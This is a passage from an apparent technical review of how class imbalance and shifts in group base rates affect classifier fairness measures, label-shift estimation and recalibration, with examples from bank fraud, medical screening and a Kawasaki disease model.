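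Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute the decline and the wider disparities to the shift in outcome frequency. This fits well with their finding that the model's probabilities below 0.6 were too low among the opioid-exposed patients, as one would expect of a model trained where the outcome was rarer. It does not explain the AUC results, because class frequencies alone do not affect the AUC. Something else about the patients or their records must have differed between the two health systems, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine covariate shift.

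Retraining is the more informative test because it removes the mismatch in frequencies. The retrained model still performed worse for opioid-exposed patients, as did XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A likely reason is that earlier opioid use is a strong predictor that everyone in the exposed group shares, which leaves the model less information for ranking them.

The study also reports that the model offered a benefit for exposed patients only at thresholds of about 0.5 and above, compared with about 0.2 in the general cohort. This difference may reflect little more than the groups' base rates. The study compares the model with treating everyone as high-risk, using net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit exactly when the threshold is below the group's base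 rate. If about half of the exposed patients went on to prolonged use, treating them all is hard to beat at any threshold much below 0.5, however good the model.

### Bank fraud among older customers

*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) uses a million bank-fraud records in which both the classes and the groups are badly imbalanced. A generative model produced these records from real ones to protect privacy. The training set holds 90% of the generated records.

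| Customers | Fraud | Not fraud | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 1,332 | 37,062 | 3.5% |
| Under 50 | 8,594 | 853,012 | 1.0% |

The two mechanisms point at different groups here. Older customers are the small group, but younger ones have the lower base rate.

Yalcin and colleagues trained four ordinary classifiers on samples in which they balanced the age groups, the classes, both or neither. Balancing only the age groups left fraud at 1.1% of the sample, and three of the four classifiers found no fraud, though their accuracy was 99%. The fourth, naive Bayes, found 31% of it. When the researchers instead made half the training cases fraudulent and left the age groups alone, the classifiers found between 73% and 79% of the fraud. Balancing the age groups as well made little difference. In two other datasets, where 6% and 8% of cases were fraudulent, the same three classifiers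 also found no fraud when the researchers balanced only the groups.

The prior term predicts this result. With a fraud prior of 1.1% and a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags a case only if its features are at least 90 times as typical of fraud as of honest business. Changing the mix of age groups does not alter that requirement. The useless classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, because their recall is zero for both old and young people.

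The study does not report recall by age, so it is unclear whether imbalance made the detectors miss fraud more often in one age group. It measures fairness by dividing the share of older customers flagged as fraudulent by the share of younger customers flagged, and treats values from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. A perfect detector would fail this test on the original data, scoring about 3.5, because fraud is about 3.5 times as common among older customers.

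The precision figures also need caution. The paper lists a precision of nearly 80% for the ordinary classifiers trained on balanced classes, but if the test set has the original share of fraud, as the paper says, the reported recall and accuracy imply a precision of 3% or 4%. The figures only make sense if about half the test cases are fraudulent. Recall does not depend on the share of fraud, so the contrast between balancing classes and balancing groups still holds.

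### Other causes of unequal recall

A controlled experiment on tweets helps separate the effect of class imbalance from that of differences in base rate between groups. In *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict whether a tweet's mood was positive or negative. They kept the classes at 50:50 but raised the share of Black authors among positive tweets, and of white authors among negative ones, from 50% to 80%. Their fairness score is one minus the average gap between the groups in true positive and true negative rates. An ordinary model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.61.

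The association between group and class can explain the fall, but class imbalance cannot, because the classes were equally frequent throughout. Even when groups and classes were both balanced, the score was only 0.87, which leaves a gap of 13 points that frequencies do not explain. Balancing changes how often each kind of case appears but not what the cases look like, so a gap can remain. Ma and colleagues found a larger remaining gap in one of their simulations, where giving all four combinations of group and class equal weight reduced the equal-opportunity gap only from 28 points to 24 (synthetic examples did slightly better).

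The tweet experiment also undermines the simple remedy suggested by the composition example. When 90% of tweets were positive and race was strongly associated with mood, a method that favours the rare class but ignores groups raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to 0.79, but lowered fairness from 0.70 to 0.62. Helping a rare class narrows a gap between groups only if the members of each group benefit about equally.

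Some classes are harder to recognise than others, regardless of how common they are. The commercial X-ray product described earlier found collapsed lungs more reliably than the far more common atelectasis, and classes can differ in accuracy even when the training data are balanced. A group with many hard cases will have lower recall, just as a group with many rare ones will, so the composition effect does not prove that rarity caused the lower recall.

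Features can also be less informative for one group. In the blood test example, suppose B had its own classifier, trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy members. Its cut would be at 0.75 and its recall would be 77%, compared with 84% for a classifier built the same way for A. Recall is lower in B because the illness moves the marker less, not because of class frequencies, and only a better test would help.

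Recall can differ between groups even when a model estimates everyone's risk exactly. Suppose such a model flags people whose risk exceeds 50%. In one group, half the members have a risk of 80% and half a risk of 10%. In the other, a fifth have a risk of 80% and the rest 10%. The model finds 89% of the positives in the first group and 67% in the second, because a larger share of the second group's cases occur among people at low risk. Pfohl and colleagues argue for reasons like this that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. They recommend also comparing members of different groups who have the same features, which would show no difference in this example.

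All these comparisons assume correct labels. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in medical image datasets, trained models on the result and tested them on correct labels. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and group. The harm depended on how easily a model could identify a patient's group from the image. Where a classifier for group membership had an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model learned the right pattern from the correctly labelled group. On chest X-rays, from which models can easily identify sex, age and race, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to distinguish.

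Unrecorded illness in one group is easy to mistake for a real difference in prevalence. If 20% of people are ill in both group A and group B, but a quarter of the cases in B go unrecorded, B's base rate appears to be 15%. A developer who tested a classifier on the same records would also count some correct detections in B as false alarms.

Labels may also be missing. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the people it lent to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives conditions under which the disparity observed in such data still bounds the true disparity. With more than two groups, the pair with the largest observed disparity may not have the largest true disparity. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection into a dataset is biased, comparing groups and comparing individuals with the same features can both mislead without an explicit account of the selection.

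Jones and Glocker conclude that the cause cannot be determined from the data alone, because opposing causal accounts may fit the same observations equally well. A low recorded rate of disease in one community may mean that fewer people there are ill or that fewer of them see a doctor. A lower prior for that community is accurate if fewer people are ill, but if fewer see a doctor, it would make the model even less likely to detect disease in people the health system already overlooks.

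## Which fairness measures change when a group's base rate changes

A hospital or bank that tested its model for fairness may find that the result no longer holds after a group-conditional prior shift. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalised odds carries over to the new population unchanged, while demographic parity and predictive parity usually do not.

The proof for equalised odds applies the earlier point about recall within each group. A fixed classifier keeps the same recall and false positive rate however many members are ill, so a model that was unfair by this measure stays equally unfair. Chen, Raab and colleagues had already noted this in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) and put an upper limit on how much demographic parity can change. Asiaee and Aryan add exact formulas.

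### Two districts and one screening test

Take the screening test from the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and use it in two districts, East and West, where 30% of people are ill. Illness in West then rises to 50%. Two formulas give the consequences:

positive rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

PPV = (base rate × TPR) / positive rate

The positive rate is the share of people who receive a positive result. The table shows counts per 1,000 people.

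| | East, and West before the rise | West after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 300 | 500 |
| Ill people found | 240 | 400 |
| Ill people missed | 60 | 100 |
| False alarms | 70 | 50 |
| TPR and FPR | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Positive rate | 31% | 45% |
| PPV | 77% | 89% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 9% | 18% |

At first the test satisfies all the fairness measures introduced earlier. After one group's base rate rises, the same test still has an equalised-odds gap of zero, but it no longer satisfies demographic parity or predictive parity.

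The positive rate rises linearly, by TPR − FPR, or 0.7 points, for each extra percentage point of illness. PPV follows a curve, because the odds that a positive result is correct equal the odds of illness times TPR/FPR, which is 8 here. A rise in illness from 1% to 10% lifts PPV from 7% to 47%, while a rise from 50% to 70% lifts it only from 89% to 95%. Asiaee and Aryan warn that PPV can change sharply as base rates approach extreme values, which is true for a test like this one near zero but not near 100%.

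The last row of the table matters most to a patient in West. A negative result in West is now wrong twice as often as in East, and the number of missed people has grown by two thirds, but neither change affects equalised odds.

Calibration fails as well. Suppose the test also reported a probability of illness, which was accurate in both districts when 30% of people were ill. The rise in West multiplies everyone's odds of illness there by 7/3. A person in West with a reported probability of 50% now has a 70% chance of being ill, while a person in East with the same reported probability still has a 50% chance. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trace this to a general property of models calibrated for a group, whose average prediction must equal that group's base rate in the calibration data and is therefore wrong once the base rate changes.

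### When demographic parity can survive

Asiaee and Aryan also show that an informative classifier can satisfy demographic parity before and after a shift only in special cases. Write Δ for a group's TPR minus its FPR, so that its positive rate is FPR + base rate × Δ. Parity requires this sum to be the same in both groups, before the shift and again after it. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the false positive rates and leaves:

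(change in A's base rate) × Δ_A = (change in B's base rate) × Δ_B

A useless classifier, with Δ equal to zero in both groups, always satisfies this condition. Otherwise, the two changes must offset each other exactly. If the classifier is informative in both groups and only one base rate changes, parity is lost. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, as in East and West, both base rates must move by the same number of percentage points for parity to hold.

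Suppose the groups have different error rates. Group A has a base rate of 40%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, while group B has 20%, 90% and 25%. Both groups have a positive rate of 38%. If A's base rate rises to 50%, B's must rise to 30.8% to keep parity, which brings both positive rates to 45%. Contrary to what a remark in the paper suggests, multiplying both base rates by the same factor preserves parity only when the groups have equal FPRs. In this example, doubling both base rates gives positive rates of 66% and 51%.

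Predictive parity also has an exception. The odds that a positive prediction is correct equal the odds of illness times TPR/FPR, so parity survives a shift only if the shift multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor in both groups. For example, if one group's rate rose from 30% to 50%, the other's would have to rise from 10% to about 21%. Asiaee and Aryan consider predictive parity the more fragile of the two measures because its condition is curved. But each measure requires a single exact condition, and neither condition is likely to hold by chance.

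Chen and colleagues' limit is useful when a developer knows only roughly how far base rates might move. With two groups, the parity gap can grow by at most the sum of each group's base-rate change times its |TPR − FPR|. For the rise in West, the limit is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, which equals the actual increase in the gap. If illness rose by 20 points in both districts, the limit would be 28 points even though the true gap would stay at zero, because the formula uses only the size of each change, not its direction.

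The limit also means that, for the same change in base rates, a better classifier can move further from parity. A perfect classifier flags everyone who is ill and nobody else, so its positive rate equals the base rate, and any new difference in illness between groups produces an equal difference in their positive rates. A classifier that flags people by coin toss stays at parity because its positive rate doesn't depend on how many people are ill.

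### How well the predictions hold

Asiaee and Aryan tested the formulas on synthetic data with two features and two groups. They trained a classifier with base rates of 30% and 50%, then varied the rates between 10% and 70% while keeping the feature distribution fixed for each class in each group. The equalised-odds gap, defined here as the sum of the TPR and FPR differences, stayed at about 0.03. The parity gap rose linearly from near zero to over 0.2, and the PPV gap changed nonlinearly. The formulas' predictions from the training data closely matched both gaps. Because the data satisfy the assumption by construction, the test confirms the algebra and shows that sampling error need not obscure the predicted pattern, but it is not evidence that real shifts take this form.

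A second experiment resampled Adult, a standard dataset of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With base rates of 8% and 45% for the two sexes, an unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.216. With rates of 20% and 25%, the gap was still 0.149. If TPR and FPR were the same for both sexes, a five-point difference in base rates would produce a gap of at most 0.05, so the rest must come from unequal error rates. By the invariance theorem, those error rates do not change when base rates do.

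Chen and colleagues studied naturally occurring changes in about 1.6 million US census records. They trained income classifiers on each state's 2014 data and applied them to the same state's 2018 data. Over those years, the share of people earning more than $50,000 shifted far more than any of the features did. The limit on parity drift was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. Even here, the assumption that the features within each income class stay the same is doubtful. When wages rise and the $50,000 threshold doesn't, people cross it without changing their age, occupation or education, so the mix of these features among people above it changes slightly.

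Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, suggest that new diagnostic criteria might raise recorded prevalence in one group without changing how its ill or healthy members look. But new criteria seem more likely to add patients whom doctors previously counted as healthy, perhaps with milder symptoms. Recall could then fall in that group, and equalised odds might no longer hold.

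### Making groups indistinguishable

Some developers try to prevent unfairness by removing information about groups from the model. A neural network converts the features into a list of internal numbers, called a representation, and computes its score from them. One can often infer a patient's sex or ethnicity from the representation, even if nobody trained the network to encode it. Parikh and colleagues studied the effects of making the representations of different groups look alike.

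If the representations have the same distribution in every group, so do the scores, and the model satisfies demographic parity at any shared threshold. When base rates differ, demographic parity forces errors. Suppose a model must flag 40% of people in both East, where 30% are ill, and West, where 50% are. Even with perfect information about who is ill, it would have to flag 10 healthy people per 100 in East and miss 10 ill people per 100 in West. Recall would be 100% in East and 80% in West. In general, under demographic parity, two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

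Another method aligns the representations within each class, so that ill people have similar representations across groups, and so do healthy people. This produces equalised odds and allows the groups' overall distributions to differ.

Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of alignment with ordinary training on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the difference in base rates, they removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower rate in the tabular data and from women in the X-ray data. The table gives the equalised-odds gap.

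| Prediction and groups | Ordinary training | Aligned overall | Aligned within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex (Adult) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High-level occupation, by sex (Dutch census) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| High violent crime in a community, by share of Black residents | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit default in Taiwan, by sex | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending, by race (COMPAS) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
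| Fluid in the lungs on X-ray, by sex | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart on X-ray, by sex | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Overall alignment reduced the parity gap to 0.05 or less on every task, but it widened the equalised-odds gap on four of the seven. It also lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 on the Dutch data and from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult. Aligning only the final scores on the Dutch data, without altering the representation, gave a similar equalised-odds gap of 0.26 with a smaller drop in AUC.

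Incomplete removal of group information may explain the three exceptions. On the X-rays, a separate classifier could still infer sex from the aligned representations with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. The information that the method did remove may have been largely unnecessary for the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains earlier reports that such methods improve fairness.

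The Adult result also depends on the threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised TPR minus FPR on validation data. At the default of 0.5, overall alignment narrowed the equalised-odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, because the aligned model predicted few positives for any group. The fraud detectors that found no fraud were fair in the same trivial sense. The Dutch result is less sensitive to the threshold, since the gap there also widened at 0.5, from 0.06 to 0.22.

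Alignment within classes narrowed the gap on six tasks and lowered the AUC by at most 0.03. The exception was the small crime dataset, where results varied widely between training runs. The label "ill" covers different degrees of severity, so if one group's patients are typically sicker, making all ill people look alike hides a difference a doctor would want to know about.

In a further test, the researchers trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on populations with increasingly different rates. Under overall alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under alignment within classes, the equalised-odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. Asiaee and Aryan's theorems predict this pattern. The groups' calibration diverged under every method, including ordinary training.

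### Which measure should a developer keep?

Stability is an advantage of equalised odds, and Asiaee and Aryan recommend it where developers expect base rates to shift. The moral case for it is that people with the same outcome should be treated equally. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, call this horizontal equity, meaning that if two people will both repay a loan, their group should not affect how the lender treats them.

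Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates can require unequal treatment of people at the same risk. In the earlier blood test example, suppose 10% of one group and 50% of another are ill, and a clinic treats everyone whose risk exceeds 50%. The cut is then 2.10 for the first group and 1.00 for the second, and recall is 46% and 84%. A shared cut at 1.00 would equalise the error rates, but the clinic would then treat members of the first group at a risk of just over 10% while turning away members of the second at just under 50%. Pfohl and colleagues derive the same conflict for the best possible models when groups differ only in base rate. Using group membership makes the error rates unequal, while ignoring it makes the risk estimates wrong within groups.

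Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and applying one threshold to everybody. After a shift, this means updating the risk estimates for the group whose base rate changed, so equalised odds no longer stays stable. An ill person in the low-risk group can fairly object that the clinic is more likely to overlook them because few others in their group are ill. The approach also depends on accurate labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that arrest records can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences.

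Demographic parity needs no labels, so biased records cannot distort its measurement. Its legal background is the doctrine of disparate impact. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company for requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. But Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that the doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities. A parity gap that follows a real rise in illness may be justified, and closing it can do harm. If the clinic in West cut its positive rate from 45% back to 31% to match East, it could find at most 31 of every 50 ill people, a recall of 62%, even with a perfect test. For developers who are legally required to restore parity after a shift, Asiaee and Aryan offer a method called TAP-GPPS. Others have proposed proportional equality, a criterion designed for changing base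 rates.

The argument for predictive parity and calibration is that a prediction should mean the same for everyone. Otherwise, as Elzayn and Goldin point out, decisions based on it are less justified for one group, and decision-makers who notice have a reason to treat the groups differently. But Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that calibration is too easy to satisfy. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If members of different groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy people in poor areas.

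Kina and Petersen propose calibrating all groups to one common base rate. They developed the idea for X-ray models that wrongly use a chest drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung, as evidence of the collapse, so their groups are images with and without drains. Recalibration raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain was misleading, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 where the drain was a helpful clue. Under group-conditional prior shift, a recalibrated score would keep its meaning, because it depends only on how typical the features are of illness within the group, but it would not be the patient's actual risk. For example, a 50% risk in East becomes 70% when converted to a common base rate of 50%. This conversion suits a drain, whose link with the disease is an artefact of treatment, better than a group of people who really are ill less often.

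Elzayn and Goldin show how much of this conflict is unavoidable. For a model that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the calibration gap and the error-rate gaps must equal:

mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

They call this product the total unfairness budget. The formula applies to a yes-or-no test if each result is treated as a score equal to the share of people with that result who are ill. If East and West are equally large, the budget is zero before the rise in illness, since each district has half the ill people and half the healthy people. Afterwards West has 62.5% of the ill and 41.7% of the healthy, the mean squared error is 0.120, and the budget is about 0.025. Because the error rates are still equal, the whole budget comes from differences in the predictive values, with 0.011 from positive results and 0.015 from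 negative ones (the unrounded figures add up to the budget). Changing the threshold in one district could shift some of the unfairness to the error rates, but only a more accurate test or a smaller difference in illness rates between the districts would reduce the total.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the weighted sum, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps. The sum also leaves out demographic parity, on which accuracy has nearly the opposite effect. A perfect test has a budget of zero but the largest possible drift in parity. A growing parity gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether more people are ill.

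The positive-rate formula gives a partial check on the assumption that the features of ill and healthy people stay the same. If they do, and recorded illness in West rises from 30% to 50%, the test's positive rate must rise from 31% to 45%. If it stays at 31%, the assumption is false, perhaps because doctors have begun to record cases they used to overlook.

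## Estimating class frequencies in deployment and correcting the outputs

If only the class frequencies have changed, a calibrated classifier does not need retraining. It is enough to multiply each class's posterior by that class's importance weight and then divide by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

corrected P(class | x) = weight(class) × P(class | x) / sum over all classes of weight × P(class | x)

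The patient in the earlier dengue example had a 37% probability of dengue under the Philippine prior. The weights for Thailand are 3.7 for dengue and 0.47 for everything else. Multiplying the probabilities, 0.37 and 0.63, by these weights gives 1.37 and 0.30. Dividing 1.37 by the sum of the two gives 82%, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave with the Thai prior.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives the formula by writing Bayes' rule once for each population and assuming that the features within each class have the same distribution in both. The only remaining unknown is how much more common the features x are in one population than in the other. This ratio is the same for every class, so dividing by the sum over all classes removes it.

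The correction adds the logarithm of each class's weight to that class's logit. With two classes, this adds one constant to the log-odds, 2.07 in the dengue example. Medical researchers usually fit this constant to local outcomes and call the procedure intercept recalibration. Lowering the threshold on the uncorrected probability from 50% to 11% would produce the same decisions in the example.

The correction cannot restore a class that the model gives a probability of exactly zero, because zero times any weight is zero. It also requires the deployment priors, which a clinic may not know.

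### Estimating the prior from predicted labels

Return to the screening test in West, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. Illness there has risen from 30% to 50%, but the clinic knows only that 45% of results are now positive. That share is not the prior, since it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Solving the earlier positive-rate formula for the base rate corrects for both:

estimated prior = (positive rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%

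With more than two classes, the same idea leads to a system of equations. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, write it as Cω = q. Each entry of C, the confusion matrix, is the share of labelled training-population cases with a particular predicted class and a particular true class. The vector q holds the share of deployment cases predicted to be in each class, and ω holds the unknown importance weights. For West, the equations are:

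0.24 × ω(ill) + 0.07 × ω(healthy) = 0.45

0.06 × ω(ill) + 0.63 × ω(healthy) = 0.55

The solution is 1.67 for illness and 0.71 for health, so again 50% of people are ill. Lipton, Wang and Smola popularised this method in 2018 as black box shift estimation. The method uses only predicted labels, so the classifier's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, but its error rates must be the same in deployment as in the labelled data.

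Suppose the TPR has in fact fallen to 70%. The test then flags 40% of people in West, and the formula estimates that 43% are ill. The clinic would underestimate how many people are ill just when the test had started to miss more of them.

The clinic could also infer a rise in illness that never happened. If 30% of people were still ill but the FPR had risen from 10% to 30%, the test would again flag 45%, and the estimate would again be 50%. More generally, Tasche notes that when a class-prior shift and a covariate shift may both have occurred, unlabelled data do not determine the shift uniquely without further constraints. A few labels help a great deal, because the share of ill people in a random sample of 100 local cases estimates the prior with a standard error of about five points, without any assumption about the test.

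#### Why weak classifiers give unstable estimates

The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies sampling error when the two rates are close. In a sample of 1,000 people, a positive rate of 45% has a standard error of 1.6 points. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the estimated prior has a standard error of 2.2 points. With rates of 50% and 40%, the standard error is nearly 16 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%. If the rates are equal, the positive rate is the same however many people are ill, so it can't be used to estimate the prior.

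The formula can even give an impossible estimate. If the original test flagged 8% of a sample, the estimated prior would be −3%.

Errors in the measured TPR and FPR add to the uncertainty in the estimated prior. The TPR error is larger for a rare class because there are few labelled examples to measure it on. With only 30 ill people in the validation data, a TPR of 80% has a standard error of 7 points, which adds an error of about 5 points to the estimated prior in West.

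Li and colleagues show how this uncertainty can undermine later steps. They used estimated weights to build prediction sets, lists of possible classes meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, sets based on point estimates of the weights included the true class less than 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues address this with a confidence region for the weights. They put an interval around every entry of C and q, and keep all non-negative weights that some combination of values within those intervals could produce. Linear programming, which finds the extremes of a quantity under linear constraints, then gives the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. An earlier method solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers, which lets the uncertainty grow at each step. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider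 than that method's, and find them consistently shorter on text, image and driving datasets.

The guarantee still produces a wide interval. For West, suppose that the clinic has 1,000 labelled cases from before the rise and 1,000 unlabelled ones from after it. Using approximate intervals for the six quantities that are all correct at once with 95% probability, the weight for illness is between 1.2 and 2.3, so between 35% and 69% of people are ill. A conventional large-sample calculation gives 44% to 56%. The first range is wider because it allows for all six errors to go in the worst direction together, which is unlikely. With exact intervals, however, this method remains valid in samples too small for the conventional calculation.

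### Estimating the prior from probabilities

Predicted labels discard information, because a case with a 51% probability of illness counts the same as one with 99%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between estimating missing information and updating the quantities that depend on it. Here the missing information is the true class of each case. The method has four steps:

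1. Start with the training priors as a guess at the deployment priors.
2. Correct every case's posterior using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected posteriors to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

When 30% of people in West were ill, the probability of illness was 77.4% after a positive result and 8.7% after a negative one. Now 45% of results are positive. In the first round, the guess equals the training prior, so the correction leaves these probabilities unchanged, and their average is 0.45 × 77.4% + 0.55 × 8.7% = 39.6%.

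In the second round, the weights are 0.396/0.300 = 1.32 for illness and 0.604/0.700 = 0.86 for health. They raise the two probabilities to 84.0% and 12.7%, and the new average is 44.8%.

| Round | Current guess | Illness after a positive result | Illness after a negative result | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 77.4% | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 84.0% | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 86.7% | 15.3% | 47.4% |
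| 4 | 47.4% | 87.8% | 16.7% | 48.7% |
| Limit | 50.0% | 88.9% | 18.2% | 50.0% |

EM gives the same estimate as the confusion matrix here because the test has only two possible results. When a model gives finer probabilities, EM can use more of the evidence. EM also computes the corrected posteriors as part of estimating the class frequencies.

EM can give wrong estimates because it assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the model reported 90% after a positive result instead of 77.4%, and the true share of people who were ill was still 30%. With 31% of results positive, the average probability would be 34% in the first round, and EM would eventually settle at 36%.

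One remedy is to replace the training prior in the formula with the model's average output on data from the training population, here 34%. EM then makes no correction when there is no shift. This fixes only the average, so the individual probabilities may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues got better estimates from the true class counts when their image classifiers were uncalibrated, so the average output is not reliably better.

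The more dependable remedy is to calibrate the model first, on labelled data. EM needs correct probabilities for all classes, not just the most probable one. Temperature scaling cannot ensure this with its single constant, so researchers often add an offset for each class, a method called bias-corrected temperature scaling.

### Updating the estimate case by case

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies less on exact probabilities. It first counts the predicted labels of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each using the current estimate of the priors, and adds its most probable class to the count. Once every case has a label, the method corrects all the cases using the resulting estimate and counts the labels again.

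They tested it by drawing random class frequencies for two image datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals. One class made up 46% of the images in an example of a strong shift, and four of the ten classes made up 99% in an example of an extreme shift. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 50 draws. The researchers had 2,500 labelled images for calibration and measuring the confusion matrix.

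| Estimator | Strong shift, uncalibrated | Strong shift, calibrated | Extreme shift, uncalibrated | Extreme shift, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 9.2 | – | 50.1 | – |
| Confusion matrix, with regularisation | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| EM | 3.4 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Incremental updating | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 2.1 |

Calibration here means bias-corrected temperature scaling. The confusion matrix gave the best estimates without calibration, as expected, because it does not use the probabilities, but incremental updating did best once the probabilities were calibrated. The choice of calibration method mattered more than the choice between EM and incremental updating. Under extreme shift, vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, reduced the errors of the two methods to 0.9 and 0.8.

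Incremental updating also requires an accurate classifier, because it counts the labels the classifier assigns. In West, every positive result would add one ill person to the count and every negative result one healthy person. The correction changes the probabilities but moves no case across 50%, so the estimate would stay at 45%. Accurate image classifiers make few labelling errors. The experiments drew their shifted test sets from the same image collections, so they do not show how the method performs when the classes also change appearance.

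Some deployments need an estimate that keeps up with a changing population. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, separates the evidence for each case from the training prior and compares it with a moving threshold:

threshold = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case) × (negatives / positives)

In the earlier blood test, where the greater harm of a missed illness offset the 10% prior, this threshold was 1/9 × 9 = 1. If half the people became ill, it would fall to 1/9. Alsulaimawi's algorithm estimates the current class ratio without true labels, using cases it classifies confidently. It outperformed existing methods under severe simulated shifts. But its estimate of the prior depends on its own classifications, so it needs conditions that keep early mistakes from reinforcing themselves.

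### Accurate frequencies do not protect rare classes

Better estimates of the priors did little to improve the classifications. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly under extreme shift and did not change significantly under milder shifts. Average recall across the classes fell markedly under extreme shift because the corrected model stopped predicting classes that had become very rare.

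Posterior correction raises recall for a class that has become more common. For a class that has become rarer, it reduces total errors but misses more cases, as in the blood test. A clinic that wants to protect a rare class has to weight errors on that class more heavily, or use fixed offsets meant to give every class equal weight. If base rates have changed by different amounts in different groups, it also needs to estimate class frequencies separately for each group.

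### A Kawasaki disease model in two hospitals

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a clinical example of intercept recalibration in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. Their model predicts medium or giant aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames blood vessels and can cause these bulges in the arteries that supply the heart. The model uses seven routine features, such as the time to diagnosis and the proportions of different white blood cells.

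The researchers developed the model at a hospital in Suzhou, where 55 of 2,334 children (2.4%) had such an aneurysm. At a second hospital, in Fuzhou, 43 of 443 did (9.7%). The uncorrected model overestimated the risk in Fuzhou, where the actual number of aneurysms was only 0.21 times the number predicted. The researchers then changed only the intercept to fit the Fuzhou outcomes.

| Measure in Fuzhou | Before | After |
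|---|---|---|
| Observed cases / predicted cases | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) | 0.241 | 0.089 |
| Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The researchers attribute the miscalibration to the difference in incidence between the hospitals, but a model that had learned Suzhou's 2.4% incidence should have predicted too few aneurysms in Fuzhou, not too many.

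The likelier cause is that the researchers, to deal with class imbalance, had generated additional examples until 49% of the training cases had an aneurysm. The uncorrected model accordingly predicted an average risk of about 46% in Fuzhou. By the formula for two classes, undoing the oversampling lowers the log-odds by 3.7, and adjusting for the higher incidence in Fuzhou raises them by 1.5. The new intercept combined both adjustments, and the larger one undid the oversampling.

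The improvement is also less impressive than it looks in the table. Fitting an intercept to a dataset makes the average prediction match the outcome rate in that dataset, so a ratio of 1.00 in the same data is expected. The Brier score of 0.089 is no better than the 0.088 obtained by giving every child the same risk of 9.7%. The model ranks the children somewhat better than chance, but a new intercept cannot improve the ranking.

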